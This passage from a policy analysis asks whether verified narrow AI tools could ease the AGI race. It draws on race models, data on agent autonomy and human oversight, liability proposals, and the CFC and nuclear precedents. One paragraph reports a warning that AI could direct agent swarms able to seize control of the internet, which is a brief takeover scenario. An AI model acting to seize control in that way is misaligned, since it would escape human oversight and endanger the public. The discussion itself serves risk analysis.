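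Anthropic is also a favourable case for the view that customers drive the race. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers. It also reports that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Google can also draw on advertising profits, so losing AI customers would put less pressure on it to slow down than on Anthropic.

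### Future customers as part of the prize

Much of the expected payoff from AGI would come from future customers. The $100 trillion a year of world output that Aguirre cites attracts developers because employers might one day pay for AI instead of wages. The pursuit of customers and the pursuit of AGI therefore differ mainly in whether a developer is thinking of people who buy AI now or employers who would buy it once it could replace their staff.

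Suppose investors value a developer at $2 trillion, half for its existing kind of business and half for a 10 per cent chance of an AGI business worth $10 trillion. If verified tools took a fifth of the existing business, the developer's value would fall by a tenth, to $1.8 trillion. The tools would reduce the AGI half only if investors believed that customers would still prefer the tools after AGI arrived.

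Competition ties the two motives together further. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic believes its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Even a developer that cared only about sales would therefore have to keep improving its models. Mowshowitz reads the IPO filing as a plan to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and finds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If so, serving today's customers and pursuing AGI require much the same research.

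Verified tools could reduce the pressure customers put on developers to race, in markets where customers stop caring whether they have the newest model. A grid operator whose dispatch controller meets its specification has little reason to pay for a cleverer one. But a programmer who uses a coding agent usually benefits from a cleverer model, and customers like that keep up the pressure.

### A safer option in models of the race

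Accounts cannot show what developers would do if a safer but less profitable business became available. Economists' and philosophers' models of the race give some idea, but none includes verified tools.

The oldest of these models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has no customers. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing to one another, from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

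If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of n teams chooses

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1, two bitter rivals choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five bitter rivals, it would be 80 per cent. If two teams were only half as hostile, they would choose full safety. If two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

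Verified tools can be added to this model as an income, v, that a team keeps unless there is a disaster. Suppose first that a team must choose between selling tools and racing. Each of two bitter rivals expects a quarter of the prize from racing, because it has a 50% chance of winning and its AI then has a 50% chance of working. If one team left, the other would have no competitor and would choose full safety, so the team that left would keep v. Leaving is therefore better if v is more than a quarter of the prize.

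If both teams can sell tools while they race, as a real developer can, neither gains by leaving the race, however profitable the tools are. But the tools give each team more to lose in a disaster, so each chooses a safety level of (1 + v) ÷ 2, where v is the tools' value as a fraction of the prize. Tools worth half the prize would raise safety from 0.5 to 0.75 and halve the chance of disaster.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each company devotes a larger share to speed as the number of companies grows. Above a critical number, the companies race even though each would expect achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it might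 as well try to win. A company that left the race to sell safe tools would be just as exposed to a catastrophe.

The model also suggests that profits from tools could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many companies are in it. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also reduce the danger, because they spend some of the money on safety, but this effect reverses at the critical number of companies. A government could also make the race safer by entering it with a cautious AGI project, which would encourage private developers to be more careful. The project would put pressure on them because it competes to build AGI, which a grid controller does not.

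Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closest to separating the prize from other business. He models three developers during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each developer ends up with a business worth B unless there is a catastrophe. One of them also wins a prize worth 3B, and a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. If the developers race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

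In Gan's model, if speed no longer affected who won the prize, the takeoff would last 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent. The contest seems to account for about 91 per cent of the extra risk, but its share would be only 39 per cent if each developer first had to take full account of the danger it creates for the others. Gan took the 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest to match. He also left out what customers pay during the takeoff. His model therefore shows that developers could race this fast without current sales as a motive, but not that real developers do.

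Gan does not discuss verified tools, but his formulas give some striking results for them:

| What verified tools do | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 75% |
| Other vendors' tools halve both B and the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Other vendors' tools halve B only | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Developers' own tools triple B | 29.4 months | 49% |

The speed of the race depends on how large the prize is compared with the business a developer keeps if it loses. Winning becomes relatively more important, and the race speeds up, if other vendors take part of that business. Developers that own the tools have more to protect, so they race more slowly. To triple B, however, the tools would have to be worth as much as everything the three developers originally stood to gain. They would also have to keep their value after a rival built AI that outperformed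 every human scientist, which is hard to believe because such an AI could replace them.

Losing customers during the takeoff could also free computing power for research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a developer uses 50 per cent of its computing for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. It quotes Anthropic describing its computing as "a single, fungible pool". If tools replaced a fifth of customer use and the developer moved the spare computing to research, the takeoff would shorten from 18 months to about 17 by Gan's formulas. If the lost revenue instead left the developer with a fifth less computing overall, and its research share stayed the same, the takeoff would lengthen to about 19 months.

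Anthropic's contracts make the first outcome more likely in the short run, because the company must pay for most of the computing whether or not customers use it. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion in hand, so it could keep paying for some time. Demand for its computing has also usually exceeded supply, so the first customers to leave for verified tools would probably make room for others who were waiting.

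*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that companies may race even without a final prize. In the model, two companies earn continuous profits, which rise with a company's own capability and fall with its rival's. If the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a risk of disaster. The companies race when this risk is low and hold back without any outside rule when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible.

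This model leaves more room for tools to slow the race by serving customers. If the risk is constant once capability has passed the safety limit, two equally capable companies that start at the limit earn more by holding back together than by racing together when

annual risk of disaster > (1 − g) × growth in profits from racing.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If g is one half and racing raises both companies' profits by 20 per cent a year, they do better by holding back once the annual risk exceeds 10 per cent. If tools satisfied so many customers that racing raised profits by only 10 per cent a year, that threshold would fall to 5 per cent. The companies might still race, because each would have to trust the other to hold back, but they would have more reason to cooperate.

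### What states stand to lose

A state may want AGI for purposes that no commercial tool serves. Aguirre thinks governments publicly talk about economic and scientific leadership but privately see AGI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Outsiders can hardly check those private views. The clearest American evidence is a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the commission only advises the government. Dalrymple's example from China, a large project to make advanced chips, is even less direct evidence because chips have many uses.

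People who expect a race between states often think that coming second would be intolerable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race, assuming that the loser has no chance of survival and the winner has a slim one. Under that assumption, a higher risk of catastrophe makes states race under more conditions. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite result, largely because a company that falls behind in their model can still make money.

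The disagreement therefore depends on what a rival's AGI would do to a state without one. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert papers on questions including whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance. If it would not, a state could survive being second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing may defeat its own purpose by making an opponent more likely to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the other side in 2024, calling hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*).

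Income from supply-chain software would do little to reassure a government that fears defeat, but verified defences might do more. If a country could prove that its power stations and military networks resist intrusion, a rival's lead in AI would threaten it less. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this would resemble a fall in enmity between teams, which makes every team more careful.

### The calls for a slower pace

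In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down in developing new capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists, many of them employed by AI companies, signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown.

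People who simply wanted AGI as soon as possible would have no reason to ask for this, but people who feared losing to a rival would, as long as the rival had to slow down too. Anthropic's conditions for slowing down are consistent with that fear. The State of Brand, a trade publication, reports that Anthropic earlier offered to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

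The calls do not show whether the developers fear losing present customers or a future AGI market, since either kind of competition can trap a company. But their leaders are asking for coordination rather than a safer product to sell. They could already sell narrow tools, and doing so would not stop their rivals. For a trapped developer, verified tools would be useful mainly as a source of income during a joint slowdown, which is the role Dalrymple gave them in his game.

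Gan's model helps explain why a developer would insist on a common rule. If one of his three developers slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and most of the danger remains. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about acting alone, and find that a company that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down as well. Credibility matters in both models, and Fudenberg and Koh show why it is hard to achieve. If a company can hide its latest progress for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a promise more attractive.

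Sceptics see calls for pacing as a way to gain an advantage. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect established companies' profits. The State of Brand calls Anthropic's conditional offer "the cheapest kind of safety pledge", because the systems needed to verify a slowdown do not exist and could take more than a decade to build. Lansing points out that Anthropic opposed a demanding safety bill in California in 2024 and later endorsed a much weaker one.

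A company can sincerely call for restraint that serves its own interests. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A better test of sincerity is whether they accept limits on their own speed. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects it not to slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed. In his model, even a rule that raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent, partly because developers would race faster in response.

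## What buyers choose when both tools and agents are on offer

A developer that depends on sales has to build what customers want, and since 2025 customers have handed more and more work to agents. The best records of this come from developers and cover only their own customers, so they leave out, for example, a grid operator that bought a dispatch controller from an engineering firm.

### How much autonomy users allow

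Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action unless the user changes that setting. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, while people with about 750 sessions do so more than 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrust agents are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

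Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Agents may rarely do lasting damage, or customers may keep irreversible work away from them. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. These are shares of actions rather than customers, so an agent that edits a file fifty times is counted fifty times.

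Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, shows a less steady rise in autonomy. The September 2025 edition classed 77 per cent of business use through Anthropic's programming interface as automation, in which Claude does a task with little human input, compared with about half of use on its chat website. By February 2026, collaborative use had risen slightly on both (Anthropic, 2026).

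The product affects how much people delegate. Anthropic (2026, June edition) rated how much each conversation left for Claude to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products, and about two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more within the same tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat and office products but one instruction in Claude Code. Calculations and translations had some of the lowest ratings because the request largely determines the answer.

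OpenAI has comparable data on Codex, its agent for coding and office work, and ChatGPT, which mostly answers questions. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared three groups of users in the four weeks to 11 June 2026:

| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of the text the two products generated |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Employees of client organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
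| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The last column makes agents look more popular than they are, because agents write far more text per request. If someone asks ChatGPT ten questions and gets 500 words for each, then gives Codex one task that produces 95,000 words, Codex accounts for 95 per cent of the text but only one request in eleven. A few heavy users also produce much of the total. Codex generated 88.3 per cent of all the text for engineers at client organisations, but only 26.8 per cent of the text for the average engineer.

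OpenAI's employees had unlimited use of both an AI that advises and an agent that acts, and they moved almost entirely to the agent. This comes closest to a free choice between the two, although few other workplaces train and encourage staff so much to use agents. Their choice supports Gwern's prediction about AI that only advises but, like the spread of coding agents, it is weak evidence about verified controllers.

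Agents are also entering professions where mistakes can be expensive. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the number of weekly Codex users in its business customers' legal departments grew 108-fold between February and the summer, compared with fivefold in engineering. The legal figure started from a very low base, and in June Codex produced only 1.9 per cent of the average legal user's text.

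### What firms report

Surveys by outsiders include firms that are missing from developers' data, but their results depend heavily on who is asked and how. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. But PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesaler surveyed, 90 per cent of retailers and 85 per cent of construction firms let agents look things up but not take action. Both findings could be true, because a company may let one agent act while restricting the rest, and the two surveys may have covered different kinds of firms.

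The PYMNTS result counts against the theory that buyers limit agents only where failure is dangerous, because a wholesaler's mistaken order can cost a good deal of money but rarely injures anyone. Even technically skilled buyers are cautious. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, of 1,100 developers and other technologists in 177 countries. Use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy, and 82 per cent of respondents worried about accuracy and security.

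Many firms are not yet choosing between a tool and an agent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau, found that only 18 per cent of American firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Among those that did, 57 per cent used it in three functions or fewer. The Federal Reserve (2026) collected estimates for a similar period that range from 18 to 78 per cent. The lowest counts every firm equally, while the highest comes from another survey and gives more weight to firms with more employees. If the low figure is closer to the truth for small firms, a verified tool sold to one of them would usually replace staff or old software rather than an agent.

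### Grids, hospitals and factories

In electricity control rooms, AI mostly advises. NESO, Britain's system operator, uses machine-learning forecasts of solar power developed with the non-profit Open Climate Fix, and its engineers decide how much reserve to hold. Much of the software that acts by itself on a grid is conventional. For example, protection relays trigger the disconnection of a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds. In North America, reliability standards require certified human operators. AI has more freedom to act where its mistakes mainly cost its owner money. Tesla's Autobidder, a narrow system, decides when to buy and sell electricity for large batteries.

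Medical regulators approve AI for a stated use, which favours narrow products. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which help doctors interpret medical images. IDx-DR, authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and tells clinic staff whether to refer the patient, without an eye specialist checking the pictures. In the 900-patient trial the FDA relied on, IDx-DR correctly identified about 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and about 90 per cent of the others. Changes to the software could make such evidence out of date, so the FDA lets manufacturers have planned updates approved in advance. This works better for a device with one job than for a general model that its developer replaces every few months.

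Industrial companies have let narrow AI take direct control of equipment. In 2016 Google began using a system that recommended settings for cooling its data centres. In 2018 it let AI apply the settings directly, within limits the operators set, and they could take back control at any time. In 2022 a reinforcement-learning system made by Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, ran a distillation column in a chemical plant for 35 days. Yokogawa had first trained it in a simulator and tested it on records of the plant's past operation.

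These buyers and regulators accepted trials, simulations, fixed limits and human supervision, and none required a proof that the AI was safe. Proofs have been used for longer in conventional software. The driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, rely on safety software that its developers proved correct against a specification. The international standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends formal methods for the most critical safety software. Some buyers of industrial systems therefore understand the value of a proof, but there is little sign yet that they demand one for AI.

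These examples are also weaker evidence about buyers' preferences than they seem. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR and Yokogawa's system ran its column, nobody sold a general agent that could do either job, so the buyers were choosing between a narrow product and their existing staff or equipment.

### Why software was different

Agents spread quickly among programmers. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, and that users of Claude Code spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Programming mistakes are usually cheap to find and undo. If an agent makes a mistake in one task in twenty, and each mistake costs £50 to find and undo, the average cost is £2.50 per task, which hardly matters if the agent saves an hour of work. However, a power grid controller that issues a command every five minutes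 issues about 105,000 a year. If one command in 100,000 caused a blackout costing £50 million, the expected loss would be more than £50 million a year.

Buyers become more careful when software mistakes become harder to undo. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys in which the technology publication VentureBeat asked whether companies let agents change software already in use based on automated tests, without human review. Among companies with autonomous agents, the share allowing this for some changes or working towards it fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August. The share expecting to keep human review rose from 20 to 42 per cent. The size of the fall is uncertain because the August survey had only 140 respondents, who had chosen to take part and were not the same people as in July.

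Plumb also gives a likely reason for caution, though the survey did not ask what had changed people's minds. Of the companies that tested their AI before release, 61 per cent had an agent or another AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year. Such failures could create demand for proofs, but when asked which kind of safeguard would see the most growth in spending, 30 per cent of respondents chose human review and 21 per cent automated testing. For now, the main alternative to an unsupervised agent in these companies is a supervised agent rather than a verified tool.

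People can also check only so much of what agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half of their working week. Anthropic's employees built software to monitor their agents, although Aguirre's argument about the effort of checking suggests that buyers in this position should turn to tools that need less of it. These employees work for a company that sells agents, so other workers might have chosen differently.

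### Which jobs favour a bounded product

The usage data and the sector examples suggest that buyers' choices depend most on how much damage an undetected mistake would do and whether the job stays the same long enough for someone to define success.

| | The job is stable and success is easy to define | The job keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes are cheap to find and undo** | Ordinary automation, such as spam filters | General agents, such as coding agents |
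| **Mistakes are costly** | Bounded products with strong assurance, such as retinal screening | People, often with AI that advises them |

High stakes alone do not lead buyers to choose narrow tools. A lawyer's mistake in a merger can cost millions, but each merger is different, so a law firm is more likely to have a person check an agent's draft than to buy a verified merger tool. The best market for verified tools is in the bottom left of the table, especially for work that moves too fast for a person to approve. Grid dispatch and much of industrial control belong there.

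The pattern concerns the product a customer buys, not the technology inside it, which may still be a general model.

Other explanations fit the same evidence. Hospitals may use narrow AI because regulators approve little else, and factories because they installed it before capable agents existed. If so, buyers could switch to agents once the rules changed or their equipment wore out. Companies also adapt to agents slowly. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces. A factory may therefore be using narrow tools because it has not yet reorganised, rather than because it prefers them.

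### How to test for substitution

Even if buyers in one sector clearly preferred tools, that would not show that tools reduce overall demand for agents. For example, a hospital that saves money with a retinal screening tool might spend the savings on agents for billing.

No published study appears to examine how the arrival of a verified tool changes purchases of agents. The closest work compares more and less autonomous versions of general AI. Johnston and colleagues describe research by Yang and others on two products from the AI company Perplexity, a search product and one called Computer that carries out tasks. On matched tasks, Computer did much more of the work and finished sooner, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it. This is useful evidence about what autonomy adds, but neither product is a narrow tool with a safety proof, and the comparison covers how people use the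 products rather than how one affects sales of the other.

A direct test could follow buyers before and after a verified tool becomes available to some of them. Suppose that a vendor launches a verified controller for water-treatment plants in one region a year before it launches elsewhere. Researchers would record how much agent work plants in both regions buy, starting well before the launch, and calculate

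effect = (change where the controller is available) − (change where it is not).

If average monthly spending on agents rises from £100,000 to £130,000 in the first region and from £100,000 to £150,000 in the second, we estimate that the controller reduced spending by £20,000, or about 13 per cent, even though spending grew in both regions. This estimate is sound only if spending would have grown equally in both regions without the controller, which is more believable if it grew equally for a year or more before the launch.

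The researchers should compare all plants in each region, not just buyers of the controller with non-buyers, because plants that choose a verified controller may be unusually cautious and might have bought few agents anyway. Better still, the vendor could offer discounts to plants chosen at random, which would also let the researchers estimate the cross-price elasticity. Another group of plants could get the same controller without its proof. If that version reduced agent purchases just as much, the proof would not be the cause of the reduction.

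A controller can take some work away from agents and open other work to them, so the researchers should record the two effects separately. They should also correct for falling prices and count the general AI the vendor uses to build and update the controller.

Grid operators would make poor subjects because there are too few of them. If changes in agent spending had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across buyers, a study would need about 256 buyers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points. Water-treatment plants, hospitals and factories are numerous enough, though sites that share an owner may decide together.

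Such a study would also help test the claim that verified tools make it affordable to wait, even if purchases of agents did not fall. It would record how much the plants saved with the controller compared with their previous equipment and staff. Dalrymple's interim value share depends on this kind of income, which nobody has measured. SAILS, the ARIA-funded project on medicine supply chains, could collect similar figures on a small scale if it recorded its industrial partners' costs and agent use before its products go into service.

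## Whether safe alternatives displace agents without a law

Aguirre wants governments to restrict AGI regardless of what buyers prefer, and he values tools mainly because they would make the restrictions easier to accept. Customers would then switch to tools because the law left them little choice, though they would mind less if the tools were better.

### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre starts with computation because advanced chips are scarce and easy to count, whereas software crosses borders easily. He would cap the total computation behind a model's output, including its training, at 10²⁷ operations. He would also cap the speed at which anyone could run a model at 10²⁰ operations a second, which by his conversion takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The chips could help enforce these caps by working only with a current short-term licence, which a regulator could decline to renew.

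The caps would weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for general models, the requirement would fall about a hundredfold in five years, and a model that once needed 10²⁹ operations would fit under the cap. He accepts that regulators might have to lower the cap or replace it with capability tests.

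His second measure is strict liability for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. The liability would also be joint and several, so victims could collect the full sum from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the bill among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Licensing would follow, with requirements that rise with the number of dangerous properties:

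| System | Strong properties | Liability | Condition for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Intelligence | Fault-based | Depends on risk and use |
| Grid controller that outperforms human experts | Autonomy, intelligence | Fault-based | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Expert-level general agent | All three | Strict | Approved guarantee that the risk of major harm is bounded |
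| Any model above the caps | Any | Not applicable | Banned |

Aguirre puts liability first because legislators can clarify it quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. He also wants governments to have something to build instead of AGI. The tools chapter of Keep The Future Human proposes an American "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI, including a large effort to prove that systems have properties such as a working off switch.

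### How liability changes the purchase

No jurisdiction has deliberately allocated liability for AI agents among the companies that supply and use them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the economics of accident law to the question. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a case where the provider of a general model bears no liability and the competing firms that use it bear all the safety costs, whereas Aguirre would make the provider pay too.

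Suppose a water company with £100 million of assets needs a control system, and an accident would cost £500 million. As in the earlier verification example, the annual chance of an accident is 2 per cent without a proof and 0.1 per cent with one, and the proof adds £5 million a year to the price. The company can lose at most its own £100 million. Under Aguirre's rules, the developer of a general agent would owe the other £400 million and would presumably raise its price to cover the risk:

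| Annual cost to the company | General agent | Unverified controller | Verified controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own expected loss | £2m | £2m | £0.1m |
| Developer's expected loss, passed on in the price | £8m | £0 | £0 |
| Extra cost of the proof | £0 | £0 | £5m |
| Total | £10m | £2m | £5.1m |

The company gives up the agent, unless other benefits make the agent worth at least £8 million a year more to it. But it buys the unverified controller, so the danger to the public is as great as before. This happens because Aguirre exempts a system from strict liability if it is narrow, weak or passive, or if its developer can guarantee its safety. A narrow product is already exempt, so its vendor gains nothing more by proving it safe.

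A law that only penalises agents helps narrow tools in general, so a second rule is needed to make buyers prefer the verified ones. Ordinary negligence law might do this. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Here the proof costs £5 million a year and prevents £9.5 million of expected loss, so a court could find a vendor negligent for leaving it out. Aguirre's licensing rules would also help, because a controller that acts alone and outperforms experts would need an approved safety case.

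*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that developers deposit a large sum before releasing AGI, because no liability rule can collect more than a company owns. Developers would forfeit the deposit if they released the system without independent safety certification, even if no harm followed. In the paper's model, the larger the deposit, the larger the payoff a developer must expect from AGI before releasing it. Aguirre agrees that compensation after harm occurs is the wrong way to prevent the largest risks, and relies on regulation for those.

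### Why rules on narrow products alone can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how regulating only the finished product can make it less safe. Lawmakers might prefer this approach because the finished product is what the public uses. In the paper's economic model, a generalist company builds a general-purpose AI model, and a domain specialist adapts it for one use, such as health care. The generalist moves first and invests in performance and safety. The specialist then adds to both and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue in a fixed proportion. Customers pay more for a safer product, but each further improvement costs a company more than the last.

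In the simplest example, revenue equals performance plus safety, two companies split it equally, and raising either performance or safety by x costs x². With no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. Neither adds more because it would pay the full cost of the improvement but receive only half of the added revenue.

Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4. The product already exceeds this, so the rule looks harmless. But the generalist now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 by itself if necessary. The generalist stops investing in safety, the specialist does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The figures below follow from the formulas of Laufer and colleagues:

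| Rule | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Specialist must reach 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.538 | 0.048 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

In this example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety. A stricter requirement increases safety, but the specialist pays for all of the improvement and nearly goes out of business. When the rules bind both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. Both would have liked to invest this much without the rules, but each expected the other to save money at its expense. The rules prevent this, so Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device.

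The paper proves that, for a wide class of cost functions, there is a weak rule that backfires and a pair of rules that benefits everyone. The proofs cover only one generalist and one specialist, so they don't show how competition among several of either would change the results. The model also assumes that customers reward safety, which they may not do when the harm falls on strangers.

A vendor of verified tools is a specialist in this sense if it builds on a frontier model. Requiring proofs only for narrow products would set a high standard, so those products should become safer, as in the third row of the table. But their vendors would bear the cost and find it harder to compete with agents. The frontier developer would also have less reason to make the underlying model safe, because a proof checker would catch dangerous behaviour in the controller. The same model may run inside general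 agents that no checker guards, so proving only the narrow product safe could make the grid safer and agents more dangerous. The model of Laufer and colleagues does not include this spillover, because its generalist sells no agents, but the spillover follows from the same incentive.

### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

Advocates of limits can point to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Countries have since phased them out almost completely, and refrigerators now use other coolants.

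Whether the substitute or the law came first depended on the product. For spray cans, the substitutes came first and made a ban easy. Manufacturers could already use cheap gases such as butane, or a simple pump, and American sales of CFC sprays fell before the government banned most of them in 1978.

Refrigeration had no such alternative to CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for one in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed less likely. Its chemists had found promising compounds, but these cost more than CFCs and nobody would have bought them. DuPont resumed the work in 1986 as international negotiations advanced, and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halve their use of CFCs. Commercial plants for the main replacement refrigerant opened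 a few years later, and governments tightened the treaty into a full phase-out as substitutes arrived. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the certainty of falling CFC sales set off the industry's search for alternatives.

So in the harder case, substitutes came because of the law. But DuPont's early research also helped, because governments could agree to deep cuts more easily once the largest producer thought replacements were feasible. This supports the original plan of ARIA's programme to demonstrate a verified controller before anyone negotiated limits. It also counts against waiting for such controllers to win customers before negotiating.

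The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The new refrigerants did the same job as the old ones, whereas verified tools would do only part of what general agents can do. DuPont could expect to profit from the replacements, while a frontier developer would have to give up the potential rewards of AGI. Countries' incentives also differ. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports an American government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone. A state that fears a rival's AGI expects to lose by acting alone. Scientists can also detect violations of the treaty by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and they later attributed much of it to eastern China. Dalrymple pointed out that AI training leaves no such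 trace.

### Atoms for Peace

The nuclear precedent is closer to an exchange in which countries receive useful technology in return for restraint. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that nuclear powers share civilian technology under international supervision. The resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, helped many countries acquire research reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later made the exchange explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

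Some of the aid helped weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries with more of them were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. He argued that civilian aid trains scientists and provides equipment, so a leader who later feels threatened can build a bomb more cheaply and quickly. His 2012 book *Atomic Assistance* extended the argument.

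Critics responded in the journal that had published his article. They argued that most countries that received civilian aid never sought a bomb, and that some may have signed agreements because they already wanted one, in which case the aid didn't create that desire. Matthew Kroenig, one of the critics, had argued in earlier work that the dangerous transfers were the sensitive ones, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

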